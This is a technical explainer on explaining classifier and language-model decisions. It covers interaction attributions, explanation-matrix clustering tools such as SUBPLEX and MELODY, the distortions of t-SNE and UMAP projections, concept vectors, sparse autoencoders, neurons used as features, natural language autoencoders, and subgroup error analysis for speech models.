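The words "never" and "fails" each lower the score on their own, but their Shapley values are positive (+0.25 and +0.05) because the two together raise it. Earlier methods for scoring combinations go through every one, so they can handle only about 20 features. With 100 features, there are 79 million combinations of up to five.

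SPEX can handle about 1,000 features by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It chooses which words to hide with an error-correcting code, a method for recovering a message from a noisy signal. The patterns of hidden words mix the effects of many combinations into a limited number of sums. If a sum contains only one large effect, SPEX can identify the words responsible from how the sum's sign changes between patterns. This takes about 20,000 model runs for 100 features. With the same settings, 1,000 features take about 30,000 runs, because the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of features.

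On long texts, SPEX predicted the model's output for partly hidden inputs up to 20 percent better than methods that score features one at a time. For one question with 128 sentences of background, its top three-sentence combination consisted of the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if many combinations matter.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that important combinations usually contain smaller important ones. In tests on film reviews and captioned images, removing one feature from an important combination left another important combination more than 80 percent of the time. Decision trees are good at finding this kind of structure, so ProxySPEX trains trees to imitate the model on partly hidden inputs and extracts the combinations from the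 trees. Running time fell less than the number of runs, about threefold for a small text model and fivefold for a larger model that handles images and text. The trees did worse in simulations without this structure.

The reviews had 256 to 512 words, so both methods can explain long texts. The images had only 60 to 85 features, counting patches and caption words together, so neither paper shows that the approach works on pixels. Adding word combinations would also make SUBPLEX's matrix much wider, because the 17,000 words in the tweets form 144 million pairs. Even if the matrix included only the few pairs that matter, many tweets would need to share those columns.

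### Cutting 17,000 words to 137

The full tweet matrix has 209 million cells, and almost all of them are zero, because a tweet with 20 different words fills only 20 of its 17,000 columns. Yuan and colleagues' imaginary data scientist, Bob, removes stop words (common words such as "to" and "in") and words with low SHAP values, which leaves 137 columns. According to Chan and colleagues, the computation k-means needs is proportional to the product of the numbers of clusters, rounds, rows and columns, so removing these columns reduces the computation in each round by a factor of about 124.

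Removing stop words and words with low attributions may also remove part of the explanation. Many standard lists of stop words include "not", which can reverse the meaning of a tweet. Rare words may also be lost if "low" refers to the average over all tweets. A word with an attribution of 0.5 in ten tweets has a sixth of the average of a word with an attribution of 0.01 in 3,000 tweets, although only the rare word ever determines how a tweet is classified. The model may also classify some tweets by many weak clues, none of them strong enough to keep. Those tweets would become rows of zeros, and k-means would group them as if they shared a reason. In the credit study, the applicants without a clear reason were the ones for whom the network relied on noise.

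A simple check would be to add up the sizes of each tweet's attributions before and after the cut. If 90 percent of the total remains, the tweet's row is still a fair summary of the explanation, but if 10 percent remains, the tweet's place in a cluster means little.

At least one uncommon word, "woman", did survive. Bob notices that it has high SHAP values in some groups and suspects the model associates it with a particular sentiment. About 50 tweets contain the word, and it is extremely important in ten. Yuan and colleagues rightly say this is too few to conclude the model is biased. More tweets would help, but a high attribution could also be legitimate if the word changes the meaning of the sentence. Replacing "woman" with "man" in the same tweets and comparing the outputs would be a more direct test.

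Even with 137 columns, Bob's first ten clusters have no clear visual structure. When he gives extra weight to "thank", "love", "good" and "bad", the clusters separate. Several of them depend mostly on a single word, so a keyword search could have found much the same tweets. In one less predictable cluster, the word "supremacist" influences the tweets, which are mostly complaints.

### Why distances lose contrast

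The squared distance between two rows *a* and *b* is

$$d^2=\sum_i a_i^2+\sum_i b_i^2-2\sum_i a_ib_i$$

If two tweets have no words in common, every product in the last sum is zero, so the distance between them depends only on how large their attributions are, not on which words they belong to. If every row has a length of 1, any two tweets without a shared word are the same distance apart, about 1.41, whether they are two complaints about the same airline or a complaint and a birthday greeting. If the lengths vary, tweets with small attributions are close together just because they are all near zero.

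Random variation in the columns reduces contrast in a different way. Suppose the model uses feature A for half the cases and feature B for the other half, with an attribution of 0.5 for the feature it uses and 0 for the other. The squared distance between two cases is 0 within a group and 0.5 between groups. Now add 1,000 columns of random numbers between 0 and 0.5. Each column adds 1/24 on average, so together they add about 42 to every squared distance. All pairs are then about 6.5 apart, and being in different groups increases that distance by less than 1 percent. The amount added to the squared distance also varies from pair to pair, typically by about 1.6, which is three times the 0.5 that separates the groups.

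### SUBPLEX's test with noise columns

Chan and colleagues tested this with 10,000 artificial cases. Feature A determined the class for the first half and feature B for the second. A random forest, a model made of many decision trees, classified the cases with 99.95 percent accuracy, and LIME's attributions correctly differed between the halves. The researchers then added between 1,000 and 10,000 columns of random numbers between 0 and 0.5 to the explanation matrix and checked whether k-means could still separate the two halves. As they added columns, k-means became much less accurate and took longer to run.

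Principal component analysis (PCA) restored most of the accuracy and made the clustering much faster. PCA finds the directions in which the rows vary most and replaces the columns with the first few of these directions. In the example with attributions of 0.5, the variance between the two groups is 0.125, while each noise column has a variance of 0.021. The direction that separates the groups therefore comes first, and PCA can discard most of the others.

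The noise in this test is easy to remove because every column varies independently and by the same amount. In real data, columns often vary together. Neighbouring pixels get similar attributions, and so do words that tend to appear in the same tweets. If 100 of the noise columns rose and fell together, their common direction would have a variance of 2.1, about 17 times that of the real groups, and PCA would keep that noise before the real groups.

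Splitting the cases into equal halves also makes the signal unusually strong. If only 50 of 12,284 cases used feature B, as with the tweets containing "woman", the variance between the groups would be 0.002, about a tenth of the variance of one noise column, and PCA would probably discard the signal. PCA also cannot fix an image matrix in which the dog is in a different place in every row.

Chan and colleagues call these "sparse noise columns", but nearly every cell in them has a value well above zero. The tweet matrix is almost all zeros, with a few meaningful numbers. The test is good evidence that PCA removes independent noise, but weak evidence that it would recover the reasons behind the tweets.

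### When the bars no longer fit on the screen

At half a centimetre per feature, SUBPLEX's list of bars is 11 centimetres long for the loans, 69 centimetres for the shortened tweet table and 85 metres for all 17,000 words. Sorting the list helps less for tweets than for loans, because each bar is an average over a group and most words are rare. If a word appears in 12 of a group's 1,200 tweets, its bar shows a hundredth of its typical attribution in those 12.

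The data scientists whom Chan and colleagues interviewed had 37 features, and already found it troublesome to go through them all because so many were hard to remember and compare. With more features, users have to rely on the scatterplot to find anything worth examining.

But the same people had trouble interpreting the scatterplot, and one of their first questions was "where are the axes in the scatterplot?" In an ordinary scatterplot, a dot further to the right might represent someone with a higher income. In most projections, moving to the right has no fixed meaning. PCA scatterplots are an exception because each axis is a weighted sum of the columns, but with 17,000 columns, that sum has 17,000 weights.

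### What t-SNE and UMAP distort

UMAP, which SUBPLEX uses, works in a similar way to t-SNE, another popular method whose mathematics makes the distortion easier to see. For each point *i*, t-SNE converts the distances to all other points into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Close neighbours get large shares, and σ<sub>*i*</sub> adjusts to how crowded the area is. The program then moves the dots on the screen until their shares, computed with a slightly different formula, match the original shares as closely as possible.

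Adding the same amount to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same number, so the shares don't change. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances, 1 and 9, makes the distances 31.6 and 31.8. These are nearly equal, but t-SNE can still draw exactly the same picture.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove that data with almost no separation can produce a perfectly separated plot. The paper also presents an altered version of a real dataset of 2,638 cells, with much weaker clusters but an almost identical plot. The property can also help, because it makes t-SNE ignore the constant 42 that the noise columns added in the earlier example. But t-SNE is still affected by the variation of 1.6 between pairs, and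 the user can't tell from the plot how weak the groups were.

When all the distances are nearly equal, small changes to the data can have large effects on a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues produced very different plots from sets of 200 points whose squared distances differed by no more than about 1 percent. In another experiment, adding one point in the middle of two high-dimensional clusters destroyed them in the plot. They also proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, and found that it often drew distant outliers inside ordinary clusters. SUBPLEX's users often selected outliers to examine, so this error would matter to them.

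Their proofs cover only t-SNE, but no method can avoid distortion completely. Thousands of tweets with no words in common can all be the same distance from one another, whereas on a flat screen at most three points can be. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves more generally that, for typical patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and other points far apart grows with the logarithm of the number of points, so two dimensions soon become too few.

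Running the projection again is a sensible check, since a cluster that disappears in the second run is suspicious. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) shows that clusters and outliers do change from run to run on some datasets. But it also shows that t-SNE and UMAP produce very stable pictures of noise on others, so a cluster that stays may still not be real.

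*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that t-SNE and UMAP are more common in visual analytics systems, which include SUBPLEX, while researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use simple linear projections such as PCA much more often. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 visual analytics papers that use projections and found that 44 percent gave no reason for their choice of method. They also interviewed 12 researchers who use projections, several of whom considered t-SNE and UMAP "immune to criticism".

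Jeon and colleagues classified the common uses by what earlier experiments had found:

| Suitable for t-SNE and UMAP | Unsuitable |
|---|---|
| Finding a point's neighbours | Judging how far apart two points are |
| Finding clusters | Judging how far apart two clusters are |
| Finding outliers | Judging how dense a cluster is |
| | Judging how well the model separates the classes |

Bergam and colleagues' results cast doubt on the table's claim about outliers, at least for t-SNE. They limit its claim about clusters more than they contradict it. Earlier proofs show that t-SNE will display strong, compact clusters if they exist, but a cluster in the picture doesn't prove that the data contains a strong one.

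SUBPLEX is partly protected from distortion in the plot because it runs k-means on the explanation matrix, not on the plotted positions. If dots of one colour are scattered over several clumps, the user can see that the clustering and the plot disagree. This protection is lost when the user draws a loop around some dots, because the new group depends on their positions on the screen.

In the loan case, Alice selects dots near the borders between groups and finds that recent inquiries and bills paid on time influence the model's output for these applicants more than for others. The attributions are real, but the applicants may not be borderline cases, because UMAP doesn't reliably preserve the distances between groups. She could instead select rows of the explanation matrix that are about equally far from two group averages. That should work with 22 features, but in a matrix with thousands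 of noisy columns, almost every row would be about equally far from both averages.

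## Can a model's learned features serve as columns?

In the month that the SUBPLEX paper named images and speech as a limitation, an overlapping team released a tool that handles tables, images and text. Chan, Nonato and colleagues (2020), in *MELODY*, kept the explanation matrix but changed what its columns stand for:

| Data | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit file | 10,459 applicants | 167 ranges of values, such as a low external risk estimate |
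| Bird photographs | 11,788 photographs of 200 species | 1,330 image patches taken from the training photographs |
| Consumer finance complaints | 22,200 complaints in ten categories | 500 topics, each a set of words with similar meanings |

All of these are shared columns. The ranges are useful even for ordinary tables. Alice, the imaginary loan analyst, had to look up the raw values to discover that account age mattered mostly at the extremes. If very new and very old accounts had their own columns, she could have seen this in the matrix.

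For the complaints, the program used Integrated Gradients to compute an attribution for each word. It then grouped the words into topics by their embeddings and gave each topic the highest attribution among its words. This lets "good" and "great" share a column. But word embeddings often place opposites close together, because people use words like "good" and "bad" in similar sentences. Using the highest attribution also hides how many words contributed, so a topic with one word at 0.3 scores the same as a topic with five words at 0.3.

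### Grouping rows and columns together

SUBPLEX groups only the rows, while MELODY also groups the columns, so a user can look at a few dozen sets of patches instead of 1,330 individual ones. MELODY needs a matrix of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Chan and colleagues suggest taking absolute values if the sign doesn't matter, but the sign matters for loans, because with absolute values an income that raises the risk by 0.3 would look the same as one that lowers it by 0.3.

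They explain the method using this small matrix:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The obvious grouping puts rows 1 and 2 together, rows 3 and 4 together, and the columns likewise. This leaves two blocks with anything in them, one holding 0.4 of the total and the other 0.6. To measure how much detail the grouping loses, MELODY rebuilds each cell from its block's total *p(r̂, ĉ)*, shared out in proportion to the row and column totals:

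$$q(r,c)=p(\hat r,\hat c)\times\frac{p(r)}{p(\hat r)}\times\frac{p(c)}{p(\hat c)}$$

The hats mark clusters. Row 3 adds up to 0.4 out of its cluster's 0.6, and so does column 4, so the cell where they meet becomes 0.6 × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 0.267. The whole rebuilt matrix is:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
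| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.133 | 0.267 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.133 |

The first block comes back exactly. The second doesn't, because rows 3 and 4 were similar but not proportional. A standard measure of the difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, adds up *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over the cells:

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.133}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.267}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.133}\approx 0.105$$

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. Leaving every row and column separate would lose nothing, but it wouldn't summarise anything either. MELODY therefore charges for each cluster and looks for the lowest total cost:

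$$T=\beta_R\times\text{row clusters}+\beta_C\times\text{column clusters}+D$$

*D* is the information lost, and the user sets the two penalties, β<sub>*R*</sub> and β<sub>*C*</sub>. With both at 0.1, and the divergence above as the loss, the small matrix gives these costs:

| Grouping | Row and column clusters | Loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything separate | 4 and 4 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Merge only identical rows and columns | 3 and 3 | 0 | 0.60 |
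| The two blocks | 2 and 2 | 0.105 | 0.505 |
| Everything together | 1 and 1 | 0.778 | 0.978 |

The two-block grouping has the lowest total score, where lower is better. With penalties below about 0.05, keeping rows 3 and 4 apart would score lower. Unlike in SUBPLEX, the user doesn't pick the number of groups, but still influences it through the penalties.

MELODY's actual *D* adds up one divergence for each row cluster and one for each column cluster, which is meant to keep large entries from dominating. As written, the formula counts every cell twice, which only doubles the loss. It can change the cells' relative weights only if the program rescales each cluster first.

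The program starts with every row and column in its own cluster. It picks a cluster at random, finds the merger that lowers the cost most, and repeats until no merger helps. Trying every possible partner is slow, since 22,200 complaints form 246 million pairs. Chan and colleagues sped this up with locality-sensitive hashing, which gives each row a set of short codes chosen so that similar rows usually share several. The program then tries only partners with many codes in common. On a laptop, the grouping took:

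| Data | Without hashing | With hashing |
|---|---|---|
| Credit file | 33 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Bird photographs | 21 minutes | 13 seconds |
| Complaints | More than 7 hours | 9 seconds |

Combining the new loss with a cap on very large attributions and a rough first grouping reduced the information lost by 78 to 99 percent. Some of this reduction may be an artefact, because capping large values makes the matrix flatter and so easier to summarise.

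### Birds and car loans

The bird classifier's prototype layer stores patches of training photographs, called prototypes. For a new photograph, the layer compares the embedding of each region with the embedding of each prototype and keeps each prototype's best match, wherever it occurs in the picture. A yellow throat therefore falls in the same column whether the bird is on the left or the right, unlike in the pixel matrix. The classifier predicts the class whose prototypes match best overall.

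MELODY sorted the photographs into 37 groups and the prototypes into 49. Chan and colleagues describe an imaginary ornithologist, Chris, who hides the small and weak groups, leaving three broad ones. In one, the network groups yellowish birds together, then tells them apart by finer patches such as the head and belly. The network misclassified many of the yellow-throated vireos in this group. Chris opens one that it classified as a blue-winged warbler and sees that the bird's beak and neck resemble patches from warbler photographs.

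Chris compares pictures, however, while the network compares embeddings. The match might depend on the yellow, the texture of the feathers or a blurred leaf behind the throat, and Chris can't tell which by looking at the patch. Chan and colleagues left a user study for later, so the bird example doesn't show that people and the network rely on the same features when they match a patch to a prototype. One test would be to recolour the vireo's throat. If the match doesn't get weaker, "yellow throat" is the wrong name for that column.

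The method also works only on a network trained with the prototype layer in place. A hospital that wants to know why its existing scan classifier made a mistake would have to build a different classifier, which may make different mistakes. The credit example has the same drawback, because Chan and colleagues trained that network on the value ranges instead of the original columns.

The complaints example avoids this problem. Its classifier is an ordinary text network, correct 84.5 percent of the time, and MELODY combines words into topics only after computing their attributions. It found 28 groups of complaints and 23 groups of topics. An imaginary analyst from the loan division selects the consumer loan complaints and finds a set of words including "auto", "bmw" and "ford". More than 120 loan complaints contain words like these, and the classifier gets 93 percent of them right. A keyword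 search would also have found complaints about cars, but it would not have shown that the classifier was relying on those words.

### Columns from example sets

We can look for columns in the embeddings of an existing image or speech network. But a single number in an embedding may not stand for anything a person could name, and the rotation experiments suggested that embedding columns can be mixed without losing much. A concept such as stripes may instead correspond to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of the numbers.

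Concept activation vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, find such a direction from examples. The user collects a set of striped pictures and a set of random ones, and runs both through the network. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of embeddings. The concept activation vector *v<sub>C</sub>* has length 1 and points straight across the boundary, towards the striped side. The score of an image *x* for the concept is

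$$S_C(x)=\nabla h\bigl(f(x)\bigr)\cdot v_C$$

where *f(x)* is the image's embedding and *h* is the rest of the network, which turns the embedding into an output such as the score for "zebra". The gradient ∇*h* lists how quickly the output rises with each number in the embedding. Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, the gradient is (0.5, 0.25) and the vector is (0.6, 0.8). The score is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5, so a small step towards "stripes" raises the zebra output by half the length of the step. The same calculation for every photograph fills a column called "stripes". For a speech model, a set of noisy recordings and a set of clean ones would give a column called "noise".

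These scores aren't attributions. A plain white horse could get a high score for stripes even though it has no stripes, because adding them would make the network more likely to classify it as a zebra. The noise scores for spoken commands had the same limitation.

The example sets cause two more problems. If all the striped pictures show animals on grassland, the direction will partly represent grass, so the procedure is worth repeating with a different set of examples. The second problem, which is harder to fix, is that the table will only contain concepts that somebody thought of in advance. Someone looking for stripes and hooves would not have collected examples of copyright tags, so the table would have no column for them.

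### Columns without example sets

Sparse autoencoders are small networks that find directions automatically by rewriting an embedding as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers at Anthropic wanted an alternative to individual neurons, which Nguyen, McLean and colleagues (2023) described as a poor unit for human understanding. Boutin, Serre and Oliver (2024) attribute this to superposition, the usual explanation, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated patterns.

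Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, used a sparse autoencoder to make something close to a data-analysis table. They wanted to know which kinds of text one language model predicts better than another. Each row is a word in its context, and there are about 80 million of them. A row starts as 770 numbers: an embedding of 768 numbers from a network called Longformer, and the probabilities that the two models gave to the word. The autoencoder turns this list, *x*, into 3,000 feature activations, *f*, and then tries to recover the original list from them:

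$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=f\,W_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the *W*s and *b*s to bring x̂ as close to *x* as possible, with a limit of 50 active features per word on average. In a batch of 100 words, for example, the program keeps the 5,000 largest activations and sets the others to zero, so one word may keep 70 features and another 30.

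The features were very specific. One covered "were" in phrases like "if you were", and another covered exclamation marks after emotional statements. The larger models did better on archaic spelling and dialect, and the models trained for chat did better on some kinds of dialogue. Averages don't show such differences. For instance, Llama-7B and OLMo-7B had almost the same perplexity (9.86 and 9.80), which measures how badly a model predicts text.

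The two probabilities would normally have little influence in a list of 770 numbers, so Tjuatja and Neubig scaled them up until they made up 70 percent of the list's total magnitude. This is much like steering in SUBPLEX and carries the same danger. An autoencoder that has to reproduce performance differences will produce features that reflect them, so each difference is worth checking on new text.

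The features also describe the text, not the inside of either language model, because the embeddings come from Longformer. Explaining a classifier's decision would require an autoencoder trained on the classifier's own embeddings. It would also require a way to turn activations into attributions, such as multiplying each activation by how quickly the output rises along that feature's direction. If this worked perfectly on the three six-pixel images, it would give:

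| Image | Dog | Copyright tag |
|---|---|---|
| A, dog on the left | 1 | 0 |
| B, dog on the right | 1 | 0 |
| C, tag on the left | 0 | 1 |

K-means would now group the two dogs together. The multiplication matters because a network may detect a tag without using it, and a table of activations alone would not show which tags it uses.

A recording's embeddings must also be combined, because the first layers of wav2vec2 produce 100 embeddings for two seconds of speech and SUBPLEX needs a single row. Suppose a "hum" feature has an activation of 0.2 in all 100 embeddings, and a "cough" feature has an activation of 2.0 in just one. Averaging gives 0.2 for the hum and 0.02 for the cough, so clustering the averages would tend to group recordings by background hum. Taking the maximum gives 0.2 and 2.0, so clustering the maxima would tend to group them by coughs. The same choice arises for photographs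 when a network has an embedding for each patch. Tjuatja and Neubig avoided this choice by giving every word its own row, but that doesn't suit a classifier that gives one label to a whole recording.

### Naming thousands of columns

An autoencoder's features have only numbers to identify them, unlike a bank's columns, which have names. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents software that uses language models to describe each feature in autoencoders that have far too many for people to inspect. It also introduces five new ways to score the descriptions.

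Tjuatja and Neubig also used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, they took up to 50 words with the highest activations, dropped those far below the maximum, and asked the model whether the rest formed a coherent group. If so, the model wrote a label, and in a second round it could keep the label, replace it or reject the feature. Tjuatja and Neubig corrected by hand any labels that were still slightly wrong, and discarded a feature if its examples had nothing in common or the label fitted fewer than ten of them.

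Discarding features is reasonable when the goal is a list of interesting differences, but in an explanation matrix it would remove part of the reason for some predictions, as cutting 17,000 words to 137 may have done for the tweets. An unnamed column can still separate two groups, and the user can look for the difference by opening some examples from each.

### Missing and imaginary features

Autoencoders lose information even before anyone discards a feature. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made a rough extrapolation for the best autoencoders of the time. When the reconstructed embedding replaced the original inside a language model, the model's predictions usually became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised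 Explanations of LLM Activations*, still listed unpredictable gaps in what the features cover as a weakness of the method.

Someone reading a table of learned features can't tell from it that a column is missing. If a network recognises some ships by their wake and no feature represents wakes, those ships will have rows of small numbers and end up in a cluster with other cases the features don't explain. One safeguard is to add a column for the part of the output that the features don't account for. If the output for "ship" is 0.9 with the original embedding and 0.5 with the one reconstructed from the features, the new column gets 0.4. A cluster with a high average in that column needs a closer look.

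The opposite error is to accept a convincing column that has nothing to do with what the network learned. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for the number of places they tested. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI research has the same problem. Sparse autoencoders, attributions and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. To check a "stripes" column, researchers can run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the resulting column looks just as good, the original probably reflects regularities in the photographs given to the network.

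Even good learned columns depend on the autoencoder's settings. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* says that learning a few features gives a coarse view of the model, while learning many gives a detailed one. It also reports that the features were largely the same in different models, which would help with reusing a set of columns. But each autoencoder starts from random numbers, so two runs could divide the same photographs differently, with one splitting "bird" by colour and the other by body part. Learned columns therefore need a check that a tabular column such as income does not. A careful user would train two autoencoders, match their columns by how closely their values correlate across the same images, and see whether the clusters stay the same.

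### Using neurons after all

Recent research makes individual neurons look like much better candidates for columns. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which process each word's embedding separately, are as sparse a set of features as an autoencoder's. This is compatible with the rotation results. An embedding is mostly a running total, and later layers can read any mixture of its values, but each of these neurons separately applies a nonlinear function to its input, so mixing neurons together would change what the network computes.

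The evidence for images comes from Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire. The last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, had almost no neurons that people could interpret. After now-common architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, Cammarata counts 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons as easy to interpret. Larger versions have separate neurons for kinds of car that share one neuron in smaller versions. Treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata also estimates that about 90 percent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model, have one main function. An automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had put the share of interpretable neurons in an earlier model at about 1.7 percent.

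Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Incomes of 20,000 and 200,000 differ only in amount, but a weak activation may represent a different kind of thing from a strong one. A moderate average in this neuron's column could therefore come from a few texts about the *Titanic* or many about steamships. SUBPLEX's histograms would help distinguish these cases.

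Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful in practice by using them to detect harmful text. They picked neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and their effect on the output. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

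Neurons can serve as table columns without an autoencoder or labels, and the columns stay the same as long as the model does. They also make attributions easier to compute. A neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the model's running embedding. If the activation is 3 and adding the list once raises the score for "harmful" by 0.1, the neuron contributes about 0.3, ignoring any effects through later layers. A large model has far too many neurons for SUBPLEX's bars, so someone still has to choose which ones to display.

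### Translating activity into text

The long-term goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on safety work that can produce results within about 18 months. Explaining networks completely has proved difficult, while translating their internal activity into text looks more tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

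The natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed uses text where a sparse autoencoder uses features. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. One receives an embedding and writes a description of it, and the other tries to recover the embedding from the description alone. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains the reasoning: nobody knows what an embedding really encodes, so the researchers count a description as good if it allows an accurate reconstruction. The measure of success is

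$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where *h* is the original embedding, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average embedding. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained versions reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions still miss at least a fifth of the variation.

One investigation shows how free-text descriptions can become a column. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from weak clues that the user's first language wasn't English. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question but not the answer. They also searched the descriptions from five conversations for names of languages, and found that the language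 the model eventually used appeared well before the model began writing in it. A search like this fills a column such as "mentions Russian", which means the same thing in every row.

The descriptions can contain false details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the model may describe a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, so a column for the dynasty would be safer than one for the king. A claim is also more likely to be true if it appears for several neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions reflect anything the model uses. They took a description written while the model was planning a rhyme with "rabbit", changed the rabbit in it to a mouse, and moved the model's embedding in the corresponding direction. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time.

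*LatentQA* describes a model that answers open-ended questions about embeddings. This approach suits a table better because a user could ask the same question for every row. Training the model requires embeddings paired with questions and answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that this limits training to cases where researchers can find out the right answer.

The Jacobian lens uses one fixed linear calculation per layer to identify the concepts that a language model is representing. It produces single words instead of sentences, so each column would already have a name. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they describe the work as preliminary.

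These tools would need changes to work on an image or speech classifier. A language model can learn to describe its own embeddings because it already writes text. A bird classifier can only output species names, so a separate language model would have to learn to describe its embeddings. Even copies of the original language model wrote nonsense until Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained them on summaries of the text behind each embedding. For photographs, captions could replace those summaries, but a caption such as "a small yellow bird on a branch" would not teach the language model to mention a watermark in the corner.

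## Can metadata or written descriptions turn images, speech and text into a table?

The columns of a table don't have to come from inside the network. Metadata is recorded facts about an example, such as a speaker's age or the noise level of a recording. With one row of these facts per recording, plus a note of whether the model got it right, speech becomes an ordinary table:

| Recording | Speaker | Speaking rate | Background noise | Model's answer |
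|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman, 34 | Fast | Low | Wrong |
| 2 | Man, 51 | Slow | High | Right |
| 3 | Woman, 29 | Slow | Low | Right |

"Fast" means the same thing in every row, so these columns are usable. But the table resembles the bank's original file of applicants, not SUBPLEX's explanation matrix. SHAP can't fill it with attributions, because the model receives sound and has no separate "speaking rate" input to hide. Researchers instead use these tables to find which kinds of recording the model makes the most mistakes on.

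### Searching for the worst subgroups

A subgroup here consists of all the examples that meet a set of conditions, such as "woman" and "fast speech". Its support is its share of the dataset, and its divergence is how much worse the model does on it than on everything:

$$\text{divergence}(I)=\text{error}(I)-\text{error}(\text{all})$$

If a model gets 15 percent of fast speech by women wrong and 6 percent of all recordings, the divergence is 9 percentage points.

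The number of possible subgroups grows quickly with the number of attributes. If there are ten attributes with three values each, a subgroup can either require one of an attribute's three values or ignore that attribute, so each attribute has four options. That makes 4<sup>10</sup> combinations, or 1,048,575 without the one that ignores every attribute.

Setting a minimum subgroup size makes the search manageable, because adding a condition can never make a subgroup larger. If the minimum is 100 recordings and only 60 are of women speaking fast, the program skips every narrower subgroup, such as women speaking fast in a noisy room. DivExplorer, a tool originally for tabular data, searches this way. It also uses Shapley's formula to divide a subgroup's divergence among its conditions.

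Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Subgroup Performance Analysis in Speech Models*, applied DivExplorer to four speech datasets. They used facts about the speaker, measurements such as speaking rate and length of silence, and the content, such as the action in a command. They divided each measurement into low, medium and high, and required every subgroup to contain at least 3 percent of the data. The largest search covered 47,736 subgroups and took 1.33 seconds. These were the worst subgroups for the smaller version of wav2vec2:

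| Dataset | Worst subgroup | Error in subgroup | Overall error | Divergence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Speech Commands | Men aged 22 to 40 speaking fast, with long silences and no location in the command | 39.5% | 8.3% | 31.2 |
| SLURP (commands) | Commands with the action "quirky" | 32.6% | 13.1% | 19.5 |
| IEMOCAP (emotions) | Happy speech with little energy | 55.3% | 25.3% | 29.9 |
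| LibriSpeech (transcription) | Short, fast recordings of women with few pauses | 17.3% | 6.1% | 11.2 |

Looking at one attribute at a time would have missed most of this. The error was 36 percent for happy speech as a whole, but 55 percent for happy speech with little energy. For SLURP, a single attribute was enough.

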